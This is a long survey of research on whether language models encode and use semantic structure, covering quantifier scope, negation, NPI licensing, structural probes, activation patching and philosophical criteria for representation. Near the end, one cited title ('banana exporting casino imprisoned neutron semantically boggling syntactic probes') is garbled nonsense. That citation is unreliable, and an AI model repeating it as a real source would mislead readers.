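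The score is higher even though the inverse reading has disappeared. A positive α is therefore evidence that the surface reading is available, but not that both readings are. A second control that allows only the surface reading, such as "Bachi usually meets a new pair of professors", would help test whether both are available. If they are, the ratio of the two follow-ups after the ambiguous sentence should fall between the ratios after the two controls.

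Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a sentence can have a given meaning. Kamath and colleagues did this with true-or-false questions, and GPT-4 got only 64 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They suspect that such questions understate models' abilities by requiring models to reason about language rather than use it.

Matching people's average ratings would also not show that a model interprets scope as people do. In the radio and television study, the average rating for "Everything I've heard him say has not been good" was near the middle of the scale because some participants chose "nothing" and others "not everything". Another sentence had a similar average because participants agreed on the midpoint. A model that gave each reading a probability of one half would match both averages. It might have computed both readings without selecting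 one, or it might have a single interpretation that leaves the scope open. Both possibilities could produce the same probabilities for every follow-up, so distinguishing them would require examining the model's internal states.

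## Do models encode scope internally, and do they use it?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have probed a language model's hidden states for the difference between surface and inverse quantifier scope. Fang and colleagues, among others, have measured which reading a model's output favors. The nearest evidence about hidden states comes from work on negation, on inference with several quantifiers, and on syntax that standard annotation leaves out.

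### Monotonicity and negative polarity items

Negation reverses the direction of inferences between specific and general phrases. "Mary ate chocolate cookies" entails "Mary ate cookies", but "Mary didn't eat cookies" entails "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies". Semanticists call a position upward monotone if replacing a phrase there with a more general one always keeps a true sentence true, and downward monotone if replacing it with a more specific one always does. Negation creates downward monotone positions, as do "nobody", "rarely" and "if".

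To a good approximation, negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever" are acceptable only in downward monotone positions, within the scope of the word that makes those positions downward monotone. Linguists say that this word licenses the item. Monotonicity also seems to matter psychologically, since how plausible someone finds the inference about cookies predicts how acceptable they find "Mary didn't eat any cookies".

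Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, tested whether language models make the same connection. They trained five LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time and updates a running state, on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. Their test sentences cover nine kinds of environment, each with a downward monotone version and a minimally different upward monotone one. A linear probe predicted the version from the state just before the polarity item. Trained on all nine environments, the probe was 97 per cent accurate.

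A probe could reach that score by learning nine separate lists of words, so the researchers also trained it on eight environments and tested it on the ninth. The table shows six of the results, along with how often the models gave a polarity item a higher probability in the version of the sentence that allows it.

| Words contrasted | Probe on held-out environment | Same, no polarity items in the model's training text | Polarity item more probable where allowed | Same, none seen in this environment |
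|---|---|---|---|---|
| no / some | 97% | 94% | 93% | 89% |
| not / really | 91% | 86% | 82% | 69% |
| rarely / sometimes | 93% | 88% | 88% | 81% |
| if / while | 81% | 89% | 80% | 65% |
| every / some | 78% | 77% | 79% | 69% |
| oldest / old | 66% | 57% | 76% | 72% |

The first column is good evidence that the LSTMs encode something these environments have in common, though the evidence is weaker for superlatives such as "oldest".

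To find out whether the model uses what the probe detects, Jumelet and colleagues compared the probe's weights with the model's output weights. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying its state by a vector for that word. If the vector for "any" points in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights, a state that the probe scores as more downward monotone also tends to give "any" a higher score.

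They ranked all 50,000 words in the vocabulary by how closely their vectors matched the probe's direction, and took the median rank of eleven polarity items. For the probe trained on all environments, the median was 9, close to the best possible median of 6, which the items would have if they filled the top eleven places. Probes trained on a single environment gave medians from 14 for adverbs to 14,124 for simple questions such as "Did the boy ever listen?".

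A rank shows only that polarity items match the direction better than other words do. It doesn't show how strong the match is, or how much of the model's preference for "any" depends on the direction. The researchers did not erase the direction and check whether that preference disappeared.

The probe might also have detected only that a polarity item was likely to come next. To check this, Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 40 polarity items from the training text and trained new LSTMs on the rest. The probe with all nine environments still scored 95 per cent. These models could not have learned where "any" goes, so the probe must have found something else that the downward monotone versions share.

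The researchers also trained models on data with polarity items removed from one environment at a time. For example, one model's data included "not" and "any", but never "any" after "not". That model still gave polarity items higher probability after "not" than after "really" in 69 per cent of pairs. Some drops in accuracy were substantial relative to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although Jumelet and colleagues describe the drops as slight. For "if", accuracy fell from 30 points above chance to 15. The models evidently generalize to new environments, but they also rely on particular words having appeared together in training.

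It remains unclear whether the shared property is monotonicity. Jumelet and colleagues ask whether the models learn which inferences are valid or some other feature that these environments share. "Every" would allow a sharper test because it creates a downward monotone position in its own noun phrase ("every senator who had ever …") but not in the rest of the sentence. They instead compare "every" with "some" at the same position, so a model only needs to distinguish the two words. The test pairs generally vary which word comes before the polarity item, not whether the item falls within that word's scope.

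### The scope of "not" or the same clause?

Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2023), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, looked at how far the influence of "not" extends. They divided sentences such as "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave" into zones:

| Words | Within the scope of "not"? | Does "not" license "any" here? |
|---|---|---|
| I see | no | no |
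| I (before "don't") | yes | no |
| know anyone here | yes | yes |
| I must leave | no | no |

Their probe received the state of one randomly chosen word and predicted whether "not" occurred anywhere in the sentence. The chosen word was never "not" itself or an auxiliary verb that could contract with it. They trained the probe on 64,000 sentences, half of them with "not". Across two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa, the probe was 72 to 77 per cent accurate.

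If models encode scope, a probe should detect "not" more accurately from words inside its scope than from words outside it. But words inside its scope are also usually closer to it, and the probe's accuracy fell steadily with distance. Kletz and colleagues therefore compared words at the same distance from "not", some inside its scope and some outside. On average, the probe was 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate for words inside.

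A second probe tested whether this information is specific enough to predict a polarity item. The researchers hid a word such as "any" or "some" and used the probe to predict its type, again from the state of one other word. This was harder, and accuracy on ordinary test sentences was between 57 and 69 per cent. In sentences where "not" licensed the hidden word, the probe was more accurate when it used a word inside the scope of "not" than one outside it, by between 1.4 points (in the smaller RoBERTa) and 8.7 points (in the larger one). This advantage held across the whole scope of "not", including words before it. The result only partly fits linguistic theory, which predicts the greatest advantage where "not" licenses "any".

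**Other words show the same effect.** In these sentences, the scope of "not" is nearly the same as its clause, so the probe might detect only which words share a clause. To test this, Kletz and colleagues repeated the first experiment in the larger RoBERTa with four words that have no comparable scope. The table shows how much more accurate the probe was when given a word from the same clause.

| Word to detect | Advantage within the clause or scope |
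|---|---|
| not | 2.6 points |
| often | 5.5 points |
| house | 4.7 points |
| wrote | 3.3 points |
| big | 1.1 points |

The figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers defined the scope of "not" slightly more narrowly than a clause. Still, a word like "house" leaves at least as clear a trace in its own clause as "not" does. Kletz and colleagues conclude that the apparent encoding of negation scope may be a special case of the encoding of clause boundaries.

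Their test has another weakness, which affects "not" and the four other words. Every sentence used to compare the zones contains the word the probe is meant to detect, so the correct answer is always "yes". A probe that outputs "yes" more readily for verbs than for pronouns, for example, would look more accurate in whichever zone had more verbs. Repeating the measurements on matching sentences without "not" would show whether this happens.

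Quantifier scope avoids the problem with clauses, because a single clause can have two scope readings. In "Everything has not moved to California", "everything" is outside the scope of "not" on the surface reading and inside it on the inverse reading. Kletz and colleagues' method can't distinguish these readings, because it counts the subject as within the scope of "not" on both.

### Inference with several quantifiers

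To classify inferences between sentences with several quantifiers, a model must compute how each quantifier affects the phrases in its scope, not just detect a negative word. Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether BERT does this in steps that match a logical algorithm.

Their sentences combine "every", "not every", "some" and "no" with optional adjectives, adverbs and negation, as in "Every silly professor sells not every book". Given two such sentences, a model must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The algorithm compares matching words in the two sentences, then the phrases that contain them, and so on up to the whole sentences.

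Suppose the first sentence is "Some baker eats no bread" and the second is "Some baker eats no sweet bread". The algorithm records that "bread" is more general than "sweet bread". It then reverses this relation because "no" creates a downward monotone position, so the first sentence entails the second. We can replace the recorded relation with one from a different pair, such as "Every student reads some old book" and "Every student reads some book", where the first object phrase is more specific. If we leave "no" in place, the algorithm's answer changes from "entails" to "neither". A network that follows the algorithm should give the same new answer when we swap the hidden state that stores the relation.

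Geiger and colleagues made such swaps between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, for each step of the algorithm and many places in BERT. For the relation between object phrases, the best place was the layer 4 state at the first sentence's object adjective. For nearly every step, they found a place where BERT followed the algorithm on what they call a significant number of examples. These sets were much smaller in an LSTM trained on the same task.

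The size of a set can exaggerate the match. Swaps in both directions must give the output that the algorithm predicts for every pair of examples in the set, but only one pair needs to involve a change of answer. Successful swaps that should change the answer are therefore stronger evidence, and the comparison with probes showed that these swaps succeeded in only a few places.

After training on the task, BERT scored 88.5 per cent on new examples, but its training data included half a million pairs of sentences and the correct relation for every pair of matching phrases within them. Without these extra phrase labels, its accuracy fell to 54.5 per cent, about the same as the 54.0 per cent of an earlier model that ignores word order. The study shows that a transformer can learn to use intermediate results that depend on scope when its training labels supply them, but not that BERT had learned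 to do so from ordinary text.

The study also doesn't test inverse scope. Its labels follow one fixed tree, in which the subject's quantifier takes scope over any negation and over the object's quantifier. Each sentence is therefore labeled only for its surface reading, so a model could learn the task perfectly without the inverse reading.

In this study's probing experiments, selectivity was close to zero for quantifiers and negation. With four quantifiers, there are only 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs, so a probe can easily memorize a random label for each. Control tasks that assign random labels to words are therefore nearly useless for the words that create scope.

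### Correct negation inside, wrong answers outside

Even if a model processes negation correctly, its answers may not show this. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". For each pair, they compared the models' scores for two possible answers, one correct for each prompt.

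They also measured sensitivity, which is how often negation shifts the scores in the right direction. For example, a model that scores "bird" 6 points above "dog" after the first prompt and only 2 points above it after the second gets the second prompt wrong, but is still sensitive to the negation. The table shows results for four of the models, and its last column covers an intervention described below.

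| Model | Correct without negation | Correct with negation | Sensitive to negation | With negation, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95% | 51% | 97% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 45% | 95% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 | 92% | 56% | 95% | 64% |
| OLMo 2 | 96% | 54% | 98% | 69% |

These models are far weaker than the best current ones, so their results are poor evidence of how often today's systems get negation wrong. The contrast between accuracy and sensitivity is more interesting. Any shift in the right direction counts as sensitivity, however small, but shifts in 95 per cent of cases mean that the negation does affect the scores.

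Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in the later layers was favoring words associated with the prompt, such as "bird" after "fly". To test this, they restricted the attention heads from a given layer onward so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no useful information. This raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six models, though about a third of the answers were still wrong. The reported gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried every starting layer and chose the best one using the same prompts they tested on.

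In Llama 3.1, they also disabled attention in a few layers at a time. Doing this around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while doing it around layer 17 improved accuracy and doing it in much later layers had little effect. The model therefore uses attention around layer 14 to answer negated prompts, but attention a few layers later reduces its accuracy.

A model could process the negation in "not a gas" by making "gas" less likely, or by building a representation of what is not a gas, such as a solid. Zhou and colleagues found evidence of both. By layer 4, a linear classifier could detect almost perfectly whether a phrase like "gas" was negated, using the model's state at the end of the phrase. They then identified the words that the outputs of attention layers 10 to 18 made most and least likely. For "not a gas", "solid" was among the words made most likely.

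Another language model judged the ten most promoted words at each layer. For more than 80 per cent of prompts, it found a word related to the negated phrase's meaning in at least one layer. For more than 30 per cent, it found the original concept among the most suppressed words. With nine layers and ten words from each, a related word has 90 chances to appear, so the 80 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. But both kinds of word appeared most often at layer 14, where disabling attention did the most harm, and this is hard to explain as a coincidence.

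This is the best evidence so far that ordinary language models use negation as well as encode it. It is weaker evidence about scope, because the negated phrase always comes right after the negative word. A model could link "not" to the next phrase without representing how far the scope of "not" extends. A harder prompt would be "A substance that is not a gas or a liquid is a", because "not" has to apply to both nouns for "solid" to be the only sensible answer. If the model needed the same attention layers for this prompt, and its state at "liquid" also encoded the negation, that would be evidence about scope.

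The study also matters for work on quantifiers, because a model whose answers always favor the surface reading could still have computed the inverse reading in its middle layers and lost it later.

### Syntax beyond the annotation

Quantifier Raising creates hidden structure that ordinary dependency treebanks don't mark. Some researchers test for hidden structure without needing labels for it. They apply the structural probe, which predicts distances between words in a dependency tree, to sentences that have the same dependency tree but different structures in a richer theory of syntax. If the probe predicts different distances for these sentences, the dependency tree cannot explain the difference.

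Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, compared sentences like "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". In the first, "seemed" gives "they" no semantic role. In the second, "they" both do the wanting and would do the annoying. Many syntacticians explain such differences by proposing that "wanted" is followed by a larger clause, with a silent subject. Kennedy therefore predicted that the distance from "they" to "annoy" would be longer after "wanted".

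She tested this on 33,120 sentences with BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5. The distances between content words differed in the predicted way, but those involving "to" were unexpected. The evidence is weaker than the number of sentences suggests, because each sentence uses one of only twelve verbs, six like "seem" and six like "want". Some other difference between the two groups of verbs could explain the result.

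A companion study by the same author, *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations* (Kennedy, 2025), varied the size of the embedded clause in 18,252 questions and again found differences in BERT that the dependency trees don't explain. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, extended this design to 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used 1,000 sets of questions like these:

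- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three questions, the dependency tree puts one link between the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and its verb. Yet in most layers of all 13 models, the probe's distance was longer in the second question than in the first, and shorter in the third than in the first. The differences were about 0.1 to 0.3, compared with a typical distance of 2 to 3. The extra word "to" might explain the longer distance in the second question, but not the shorter one in the third, since the subject and verb are adjacent in both the first and third questions.

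Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, which in one influential theory are chunks of a sentence that the grammar completes as units. On their analysis, "he" and "ate" have closer representations because they share a phase, the finite clause, while a phase boundary separates "him" from "to eat". The theory is not about distances between hidden states, so Chen and Chin have to add the assumption that words in the same phase have more similar representations.

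A simpler possibility is that a probe trained on ordinary sentences treats "he ate" as a clearer case of a subject with its verb than "him eat", because "he ate" has the usual subject pronoun and a tensed verb. To rule this out, Chen and Chin used activation patching. They kept the question's words the same and replaced only the state at the main verb, for example replacing the state for "expect" with the one for "think".

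They predicted that this would increase the distance between "what" and the embedded subject but reduce the distance between that subject and its verb, and that the reverse patch would have the opposite effects. Eight of the 13 models showed all four predicted changes, and 11 showed both predicted changes for at least one of the two patches. If the direction of each change were an independent coin flip, we would expect fewer than one model to show all four, and about six to show both for at least one patch. Patches between verbs that take the same kind of clause had no consistent effect.

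This is evidence that the main verb influences how models represent the words after it. But "think" usually comes before a tensed clause, and its state probably encodes that one is likely to follow. The patch keeps the actual words fixed but may change which words the model predicts, so it doesn't fully exclude the simpler explanation. Chen and Chin also leave open whether the models use this structure in their output. Agarwal and colleagues found that structural-probe scores hardly predict grammatical performance, so one can't assume that the models use it.

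### Carrying the design over to quantifier scope

A probe could recover a sentence's surface tree perfectly and still not find the scope of its quantifiers. The dependency tree of "A child climbed every tree" is the same on both readings, and an ordinary phrase-structure tree doesn't distinguish them either. É. Kiss and Pafel describe an older theory in which surface structure directly determined the relative scope of quantifiers. It could not handle sentences like "In this office somebody speaks every official language of the UNO", where the subject is higher in the tree but a different person may speak each language.

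Quantifier Raising gives the readings different trees, with "a child" highest on the surface reading and "every tree" highest on the inverse reading. If a structural probe is sensitive to this difference, "tree" should be further from "climbed" on the inverse reading than on the surface reading, and "child" should be closer. As in Chen and Chin's study, the two distances should change in opposite directions, which a general stretching or shrinking of distances could not explain.

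A researcher could select a reading by putting a short story before the sentence, as Fang and colleagues did. The sentence would then have the same words, word order and dependency tree in both conditions. Unlike an ordinary probe for scope, the structural probe is not trained on scope labels, so it cannot learn to predict them from words in the story.

The words of the story could still affect the hidden states directly. A control sentence such as "A child climbed that tree" would help, because it has only one quantifier and is compatible with both stories. For each pair of words, the effect of scope would then be

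effect = [d(every, inverse story) − d(every, surface story)] − [d(that, inverse story) − d(that, surface story)]

where d is the probe's distance, and "every" and "that" indicate which sentence it comes from. Suppose the distance between "climbed" and "tree" is 2.6 after the inverse story and 2.3 after the surface story. In the control sentence, it is 2.5 and 2.4. The stories alone then account for 0.1 of the difference, which leaves an effect of 0.2.

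Such a result would show that the states differ with the reading, but not that the model uses the difference. A study of garden-path sentences offers a possible next step. These sentences lead readers toward one structure and then turn out to have another. In "When the dog scratched the vet left", "the vet" at first looks like the object of "scratched", but it is the subject of "left".

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) identifies features inside a model that respond to subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. In sentences like the one about the vet, the model normally preferred the misleading structure. When the researchers turned the subject features on and the object features off, and adjusted the features for clause endings, its preference reversed. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

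For scope, a researcher could run the corresponding test by looking for features that differ between the two stories, then changing them in an ambiguous sentence without a story. If the model uses those features to represent the reading, the change should shift its preference between follow-ups such as "He likes those two professors" and "It's a different pair each time". Features for the word "different" might shift the same preference, so the researcher would have to find the features with one set of sentences and stories and test them on another.

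*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) shows that activation patching can work on another subtle question from formal semantics. Repeating "France" in a list of alternatives is normally redundant, but not if the two mentions belong to different contexts. In many models, patching in the state of either mention made the continuation that fits that mention's context more likely. These models therefore represented the same word differently in each context, and the difference affected their predictions. A similar patch could transfer the state of "a child" from a sentence that has only the surface reading to an ambiguous one.

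The choice of theory matters more here than for clause size. Some theories of scope don't use movement and would not predict these changes in distance, and even supporters of Quantifier Raising disagree about where the phrases land. Researchers should therefore commit to predictions before measuring anything, because afterward they could easily find a theory that fits almost any pattern.

A null result would also be hard to interpret, because the structural probe keeps only the aspects of the hidden states that help it recover dependency trees, and scope might be encoded in the rest. A positive result might not concern structure either. As *banana exporting casino imprisoned neutron semantically boggling syntactic probes* points out, a structural probe might place "green" near "tree" because their meanings are related, without detecting that one modifies the other. "Child" and "climbed" might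 be closer after a story about one remarkable climber for a similar reason. Using several verbs and nouns with the same pair of story types would make this explanation less likely.

Finally, a model might not choose a reading. Radó and Bott, in *Underspecified representations of scope ambiguity*, discuss the possibility that people leave scope unresolved when nothing in the context settles it. If models do the same, a probe would find no reading for a sentence presented without a story. The experiment should therefore include sentences with no story, and sentences followed by a question that forces a choice. If the two readings can be distinguished only at the question, the model probably resolves scope only when something requires it, and probes that stop at the end of the sentence would miss this.

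## When does a decodable structure count as a representation of meaning?

Suppose a probe finds a noun's role in a model's hidden states, and an intervention shows that the model uses it. Whether the states represent the role in the linguist's sense still depends on what counts as representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science into probe-based tests.

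### Harding's three criteria

On Harding's account, a model's states represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information in its task, and a state can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

The table applies them to two sentences. Frances (2024) reports in *Good enough processing* that people often take the dog to be the biter in the first. The second has only the odd reading, in which one person lives in all the cities.

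| Criterion | "The dog was bitten by the man" | "Someone who inhabits every midwestern city participated" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe can tell who the agent is | A probe can tell that "someone" takes scope over "every" |
| Use | After erasure, the model can only guess who did the biting | After erasure, the model can only guess whether one person lives in all the cities |
| Misrepresentation | The model names the dog as the biter, and correcting the state makes it name the man | The model denies that one person lives in all the cities, and correcting the state reverses its answer |

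The first criterion is easy to meet, since Harding requires only a probe that succeeds on new examples. The second is stricter than the test used in most erasure experiments. The erasure must make the output of every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving the output of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Nobody can test every probe, so Harding suggests training several of each kind.

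The model's output must also get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Erasing the subject's number should bring the two closer to 50 per cent each. If "was" rose to 99 per cent instead, the output might be worse, but the verb would still be singular. In the sentence about the dog, erasing the roles should make the model predict from the words alone, probably that the dog did the biting.

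To test for misrepresentation, the researcher starts with the model's mistakes. Suppose it completes "The dog was bitten by the man. The one who did the biting was the" with "dog". The researcher adjusts the hidden state until the probes identify the man as the agent, without changing other properties, and checks whether the answer changes to "man". If the probes already identified the man as the agent before the adjustment, the mistake must arise elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues found something similar with negation, where attention in later layers made the answers less accurate.

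The adjustment might just make the word "man" more probable, so the researcher should also try the prompt "The one that got bitten was the". If the adjustment corrected the role, the model's answer to this prompt should change to "dog".

The test for scope works the same way. If plausibility overrides grammar in a model, it might answer "no" when asked whether one person lives in all the midwestern cities. Moving its state towards the surface reading should change that answer to "yes", and should also make the model answer "no" when asked whether each city could have sent a different person. An ambiguous sentence would work only if the context settled its meaning, because otherwise neither reading would be a mistake.

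Even if the correction succeeds, the state might record which noun came first, which a probe trained mostly on active sentences would mislabel as the agent. The state would then correctly record that the dog comes first, and the error would lie in how the model uses it. The two hypotheses predict different errors. A state that records the first noun would give the wrong agent in every ordinary passive, whereas one that records the agent should be correct for most passives and fail mainly where something, such as plausibility, misleads the model.

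Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes similar conditions on information and use but none on misrepresentation. A map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways is good enough for a driver who stays on them, while a driver who holds a perfect map upside down will go the wrong way. A map's accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain whether the driver succeeds or fails. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a map should help to explain any journey through the city.

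The second objection is convincing for semantics. If a state represents the agent, the model should use it when paraphrasing or translating a sentence, not only when answering a question about who did something. The first objection may be right about how to define representation, but the model's mistakes are still valuable evidence because they can distinguish hypotheses that make the same predictions whenever the model is right.

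### Truth conditions and processing

A model could meet all three criteria without computing anything like the formulas of semantics. A formula specifies when a sentence is true, but not how a person or a model works out what the sentence means. Knowlton, Pietroski and colleagues (2021), in *The mental representation of universal quantifiers*, list four ways to state the truth conditions of a sentence like "Every circle is blue":

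| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| ∀x [circle(x) → blue(x)] | Each thing that is a circle is blue |
| ¬∃x [circle(x) ∧ ¬blue(x)] | There is no circle that is not blue |
| {circles} ⊆ {blue things} | The blue things include the circles |
| {circles} = {blue circles} | The circles and the blue circles are the same things |

All four formulas are true in exactly the same situations, so judgments about truth can't distinguish them. A probe trained on such judgments would have the same labels under all four, so even perfect accuracy would not favor one of them.

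Knowlton and colleagues distinguished them with a different kind of evidence. They showed people displays of dots, asked whether a sentence such as "Each big dot is blue" was true, and then asked how many big dots there had been. People estimated the number more accurately when the sentence used "every" or "all" than when it used "each". The researchers conclude that "each" leads people to think of the dots one by one, as in the first two formulas, while "every" and "all" lead them to think of a group, as in the last two.

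One could test for a similar effect in a language model by checking whether the number of dots is easier to decode after "every" than after "each". A difference would need careful interpretation, because "each" might just be more common in texts about individuals.

Theories of scope raise the same problem. Quantifier Raising derives the inverse reading by moving a phrase, while type-shifting inserts an operator that changes how the phrases combine. Both allow the same two readings, so a probe that distinguishes the readings doesn't support one theory over the other unless we also assume something about how a tree would show up in hidden states.

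None of this counts against formal semantics, because many linguists aim to describe competence, the knowledge behind language use, and leave processing to psychology. Millière argues that interventions on language models could still help constrain theories of competence. But there may be no single correct formula to find. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may hold representations in several formats at once.

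### Leaving scope undecided

Most probes for scope would test for one reading or the other, but a system may not have resolved the ambiguity. Some semanticists propose underspecified representations, which record the parts of a sentence without fixing the order of its quantifiers. For "A child climbed every tree", such a representation would contain the two quantified phrases and the climbing relation, and be compatible with both readings. This saves work because the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of quantifiers.

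Radó and Bott distinguish underspecification from shallow processing, in which a reader works out only part of the structure. An underspecified representation is complete, so it still excludes any reading that the grammar excludes.

There is some evidence that people wait before settling on a scope reading. Dwivedi (2013), in *Interpreting Quantifier Scope Ambiguity*, had 80 people read sentences such as "Every kid climbed a tree", followed by either "The trees were in the park" or "The tree was in the park". In an earlier test, people had almost always preferred the plural continuation for these items. Readers who had already settled on the surface reading should therefore have slowed down at the singular continuation, but reading times didn't differ.

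Another 48 people read the same sentences and then answered questions such as "How many trees were climbed?" They answered 83 per cent correctly after the plural continuation but only 47 per cent after the singular one, even though it contained the words "the tree". Dwivedi concludes that people first rely on what they know about kids and trees, and work out scope only when a task requires it.

However, some of these mistakes must come from expecting several trees, because only 71 per cent of answers were correct even after "Every kid climbed that tree", which has no scope ambiguity.

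Radó and Bott found evidence that people don't wait to see a picture before they start weighing the possible scope readings. They tested 40 people on German versions of sentences like "Exactly one monkey can be found on all cards". With both "all" and "each", people preferred the inverse reading, on which each card has exactly one monkey but not necessarily the same one. The preference was weaker with "all", so the two readings should compete more. Before seeing any cards, people spent 23.5 milliseconds longer on "all" than on "each". There was no such difference in sentences without "exactly one".

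This suggests that the readers were already working out scope, even though they were told to accept any picture that fitted a possible reading. But the delay appeared in only one of two constructions. In sentences like "Exactly one animal on all cards is a monkey", reading times for "all" and "each" didn't differ anywhere from the second quantifier onwards. The results also can't show whether readers had chosen one reading or computed both and ranked them.

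The two studies used different tasks, which may explain part of their disagreement. Radó and Bott's readers had to check every sentence against pictures, while the readers in Dwivedi's first experiment answered no questions about scope. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Dwivedi did ask about scope, the answers depended on whether the first sentence was ambiguous, but the reading times for the second sentence didn't.

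**Evidence for a stored order.** If people left scope open until they needed a reading, the two readings should be equally hard to reach. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil's *Processing quantification* reviews many experiments in which the inverse reading took more effort. It also describes their own study of sentences with three quantifiers, such as "A caregiver comforted a child every night".

If the next sentence begins "The caregivers", there must have been different caregivers on different nights, so "every night" takes scope over "a caregiver". If readers had stored the order caregiver, child, night, moving "night" ahead of "caregiver" would also move it ahead of "child", so they should be ready for "the children" as well. If they had stored no order, they would have to settle the scope of "a child" separately, and two plurals should be harder than one. On several measures, two plurals were no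 harder than one. A further experiment found this advantage only when the continuation followed the ambiguous sentence.

This is evidence that people store an order of scope, although some readers may simply have found it natural that different caregivers would comfort different children. We can measure the same thing in a language model. If "the caregivers" makes "the children" more probable than "the caregiver" does, and this difference is larger after the ambiguous sentence than without it, the model may be storing an order too.

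Brasoveanu and Dotlačil also discuss "The same student saw every movie". On one reading, "every movie" takes scope over "the same student", which is inverse scope, but there is still only one student, who saw them all. Readers showed no extra effort with such sentences. The researchers suggest that people keep both an order of scope and a model of the situation, and that changing the scope takes effort only if it changes the situation.

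"The same student saw every movie" is a useful control for probes that might detect only whether several children climbed the trees. A probe for scope should classify the sentence as inverse, while a probe for the number of people should classify it as surface.

The human evidence is divided, and Frances reaches a similar conclusion in a review of 11 studies of whether people leave various kinds of ambiguity unresolved. So if a scope probe fails at the end of an ambiguous sentence, the model may have no representation of scope, or it may have one that leaves the order open. The two sentences about midwestern cities can help distinguish these possibilities. A model with an underspecified representation should assign a lower probability to the statement that each city sent its own participant when it follows the sentence with "someone who inhabits" than when it follows the one with "some inhabitant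 of". A model with no information about scope should assign it the same probability in both cases.

### Shared structure or a set of shortcuts?

The philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules guide a speaker when many sets of rules fit the speaker's behavior equally well. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Martin Davies's answer to language models. If a system follows a rule, a single component should be responsible for all the cases the rule covers, and changing that component should change all of them. In a system that has memorized each case separately, changing one component would affect only one case.

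Budding's main example comes from researchers who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model's answers to reworded prompts also changed, which suggests that the answers had a common source. Budding regards this as preliminary evidence that some models have what Davies calls tacit knowledge. The equivalent evidence for semantic roles would be a single change to the model's internal state that alters its answers about active sentences, passives and other constructions.

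Yetman argues against the view that language models only retrieve memorized patterns. One network learned the board game Othello from records that left out a quarter of the possible games, yet 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal when researchers tested it on the full range of games. A table of memorized positions could not have achieved this. But Yetman grants that success on new inputs does not prove that a system uses representations, because simple heuristics can also succeed on them. The "was" rule for finding the agent, for example, works on sentences that no one has written before.

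A model that uses heuristics may still represent meaning. Suppose it uses one shortcut for passives and another for sentences like "It was the painter that the chef pushed", but stores both results in the same part of its state, which it uses for every task that depends on the agent. The shortcuts would explain how the model finds the agent, and the shared state could still represent it. People use shortcuts too, such as taking the first noun as the subject and the noun after the verb as the object. The skeptical explanation is stronger if the model finds the answer separately for each construction, so that no single change affects them all.

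A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the researcher chose the label "agent" and another label may fit just as well. In all the sentences about the tiger and the panther, the agent is also the subject of the sentence's active form. Verbs like "see" can separate the two labels, because the tiger in "The panther was seen by the tiger" is the subject of the active form but not a typical agent. If the model used the same state for "see" and "punch", "agent" would be too narrow a label for that state.

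But some descriptions make the same predictions for every possible sentence, as the four formulas for "Every circle is blue" do, so we cannot use the model's answers to choose between them. The choice of role inventory also affects where probes find roles, and a flexible enough alignment can match a network to almost any algorithm.

Yetman leaves open whether a model's states represent features of the world or only features of text, and Harding avoids the issue by defining representation relative to a chosen task. Truth conditions relate sentences to situations, so one could describe a scene to a model, ask whether "A child climbed every tree" is true of it, and change the reading in the model's state. If a different child climbed each tree, changing the inverse reading to the surface reading should change the answer from "true" to "false". If one child climbed them all, the answer should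 stay "true", because both readings are true of that scene.

### A scale of claims

The table orders five claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about the structure | Evidence it needs | What may still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| It is decodable | A probe beats chance on held-out sentences | The probe uses particular words or word order, or has learned the task itself |
| It is selective | The probe does much better than on a suitable control task, and better than probes given only words, surface features or an untrained model's states | The probe recognizes familiar constructions |
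| It is general across constructions | The probe works on constructions, nouns and verbs that were absent from its training | The model never uses the information |
| The model uses it as the theory predicts | Interventions change the answers that depend on the structure, in several tasks, and leave other answers alone | The model uses another property that predicts the same answers |
| It is wrong in the ways the theory predicts | When the state is wrong, the answers that depend on it are wrong together, and correcting the state corrects them all | Another description makes the same predictions in every case tested |

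An intervention can show that a model uses a structure in active sentences even if nobody has tested other constructions, but the claim then applies only to active sentences.

The last step is to look for a pattern of mistakes, because a single mistake could have many causes. If a model's state marks the dog as the biter in "The dog was bitten by the man", the model should wrongly say that the dog did the biting, that the man was bitten, and that "The dog bit the man" is a paraphrase. If it makes only one of these mistakes, the problem probably lies in how it produced that answer.

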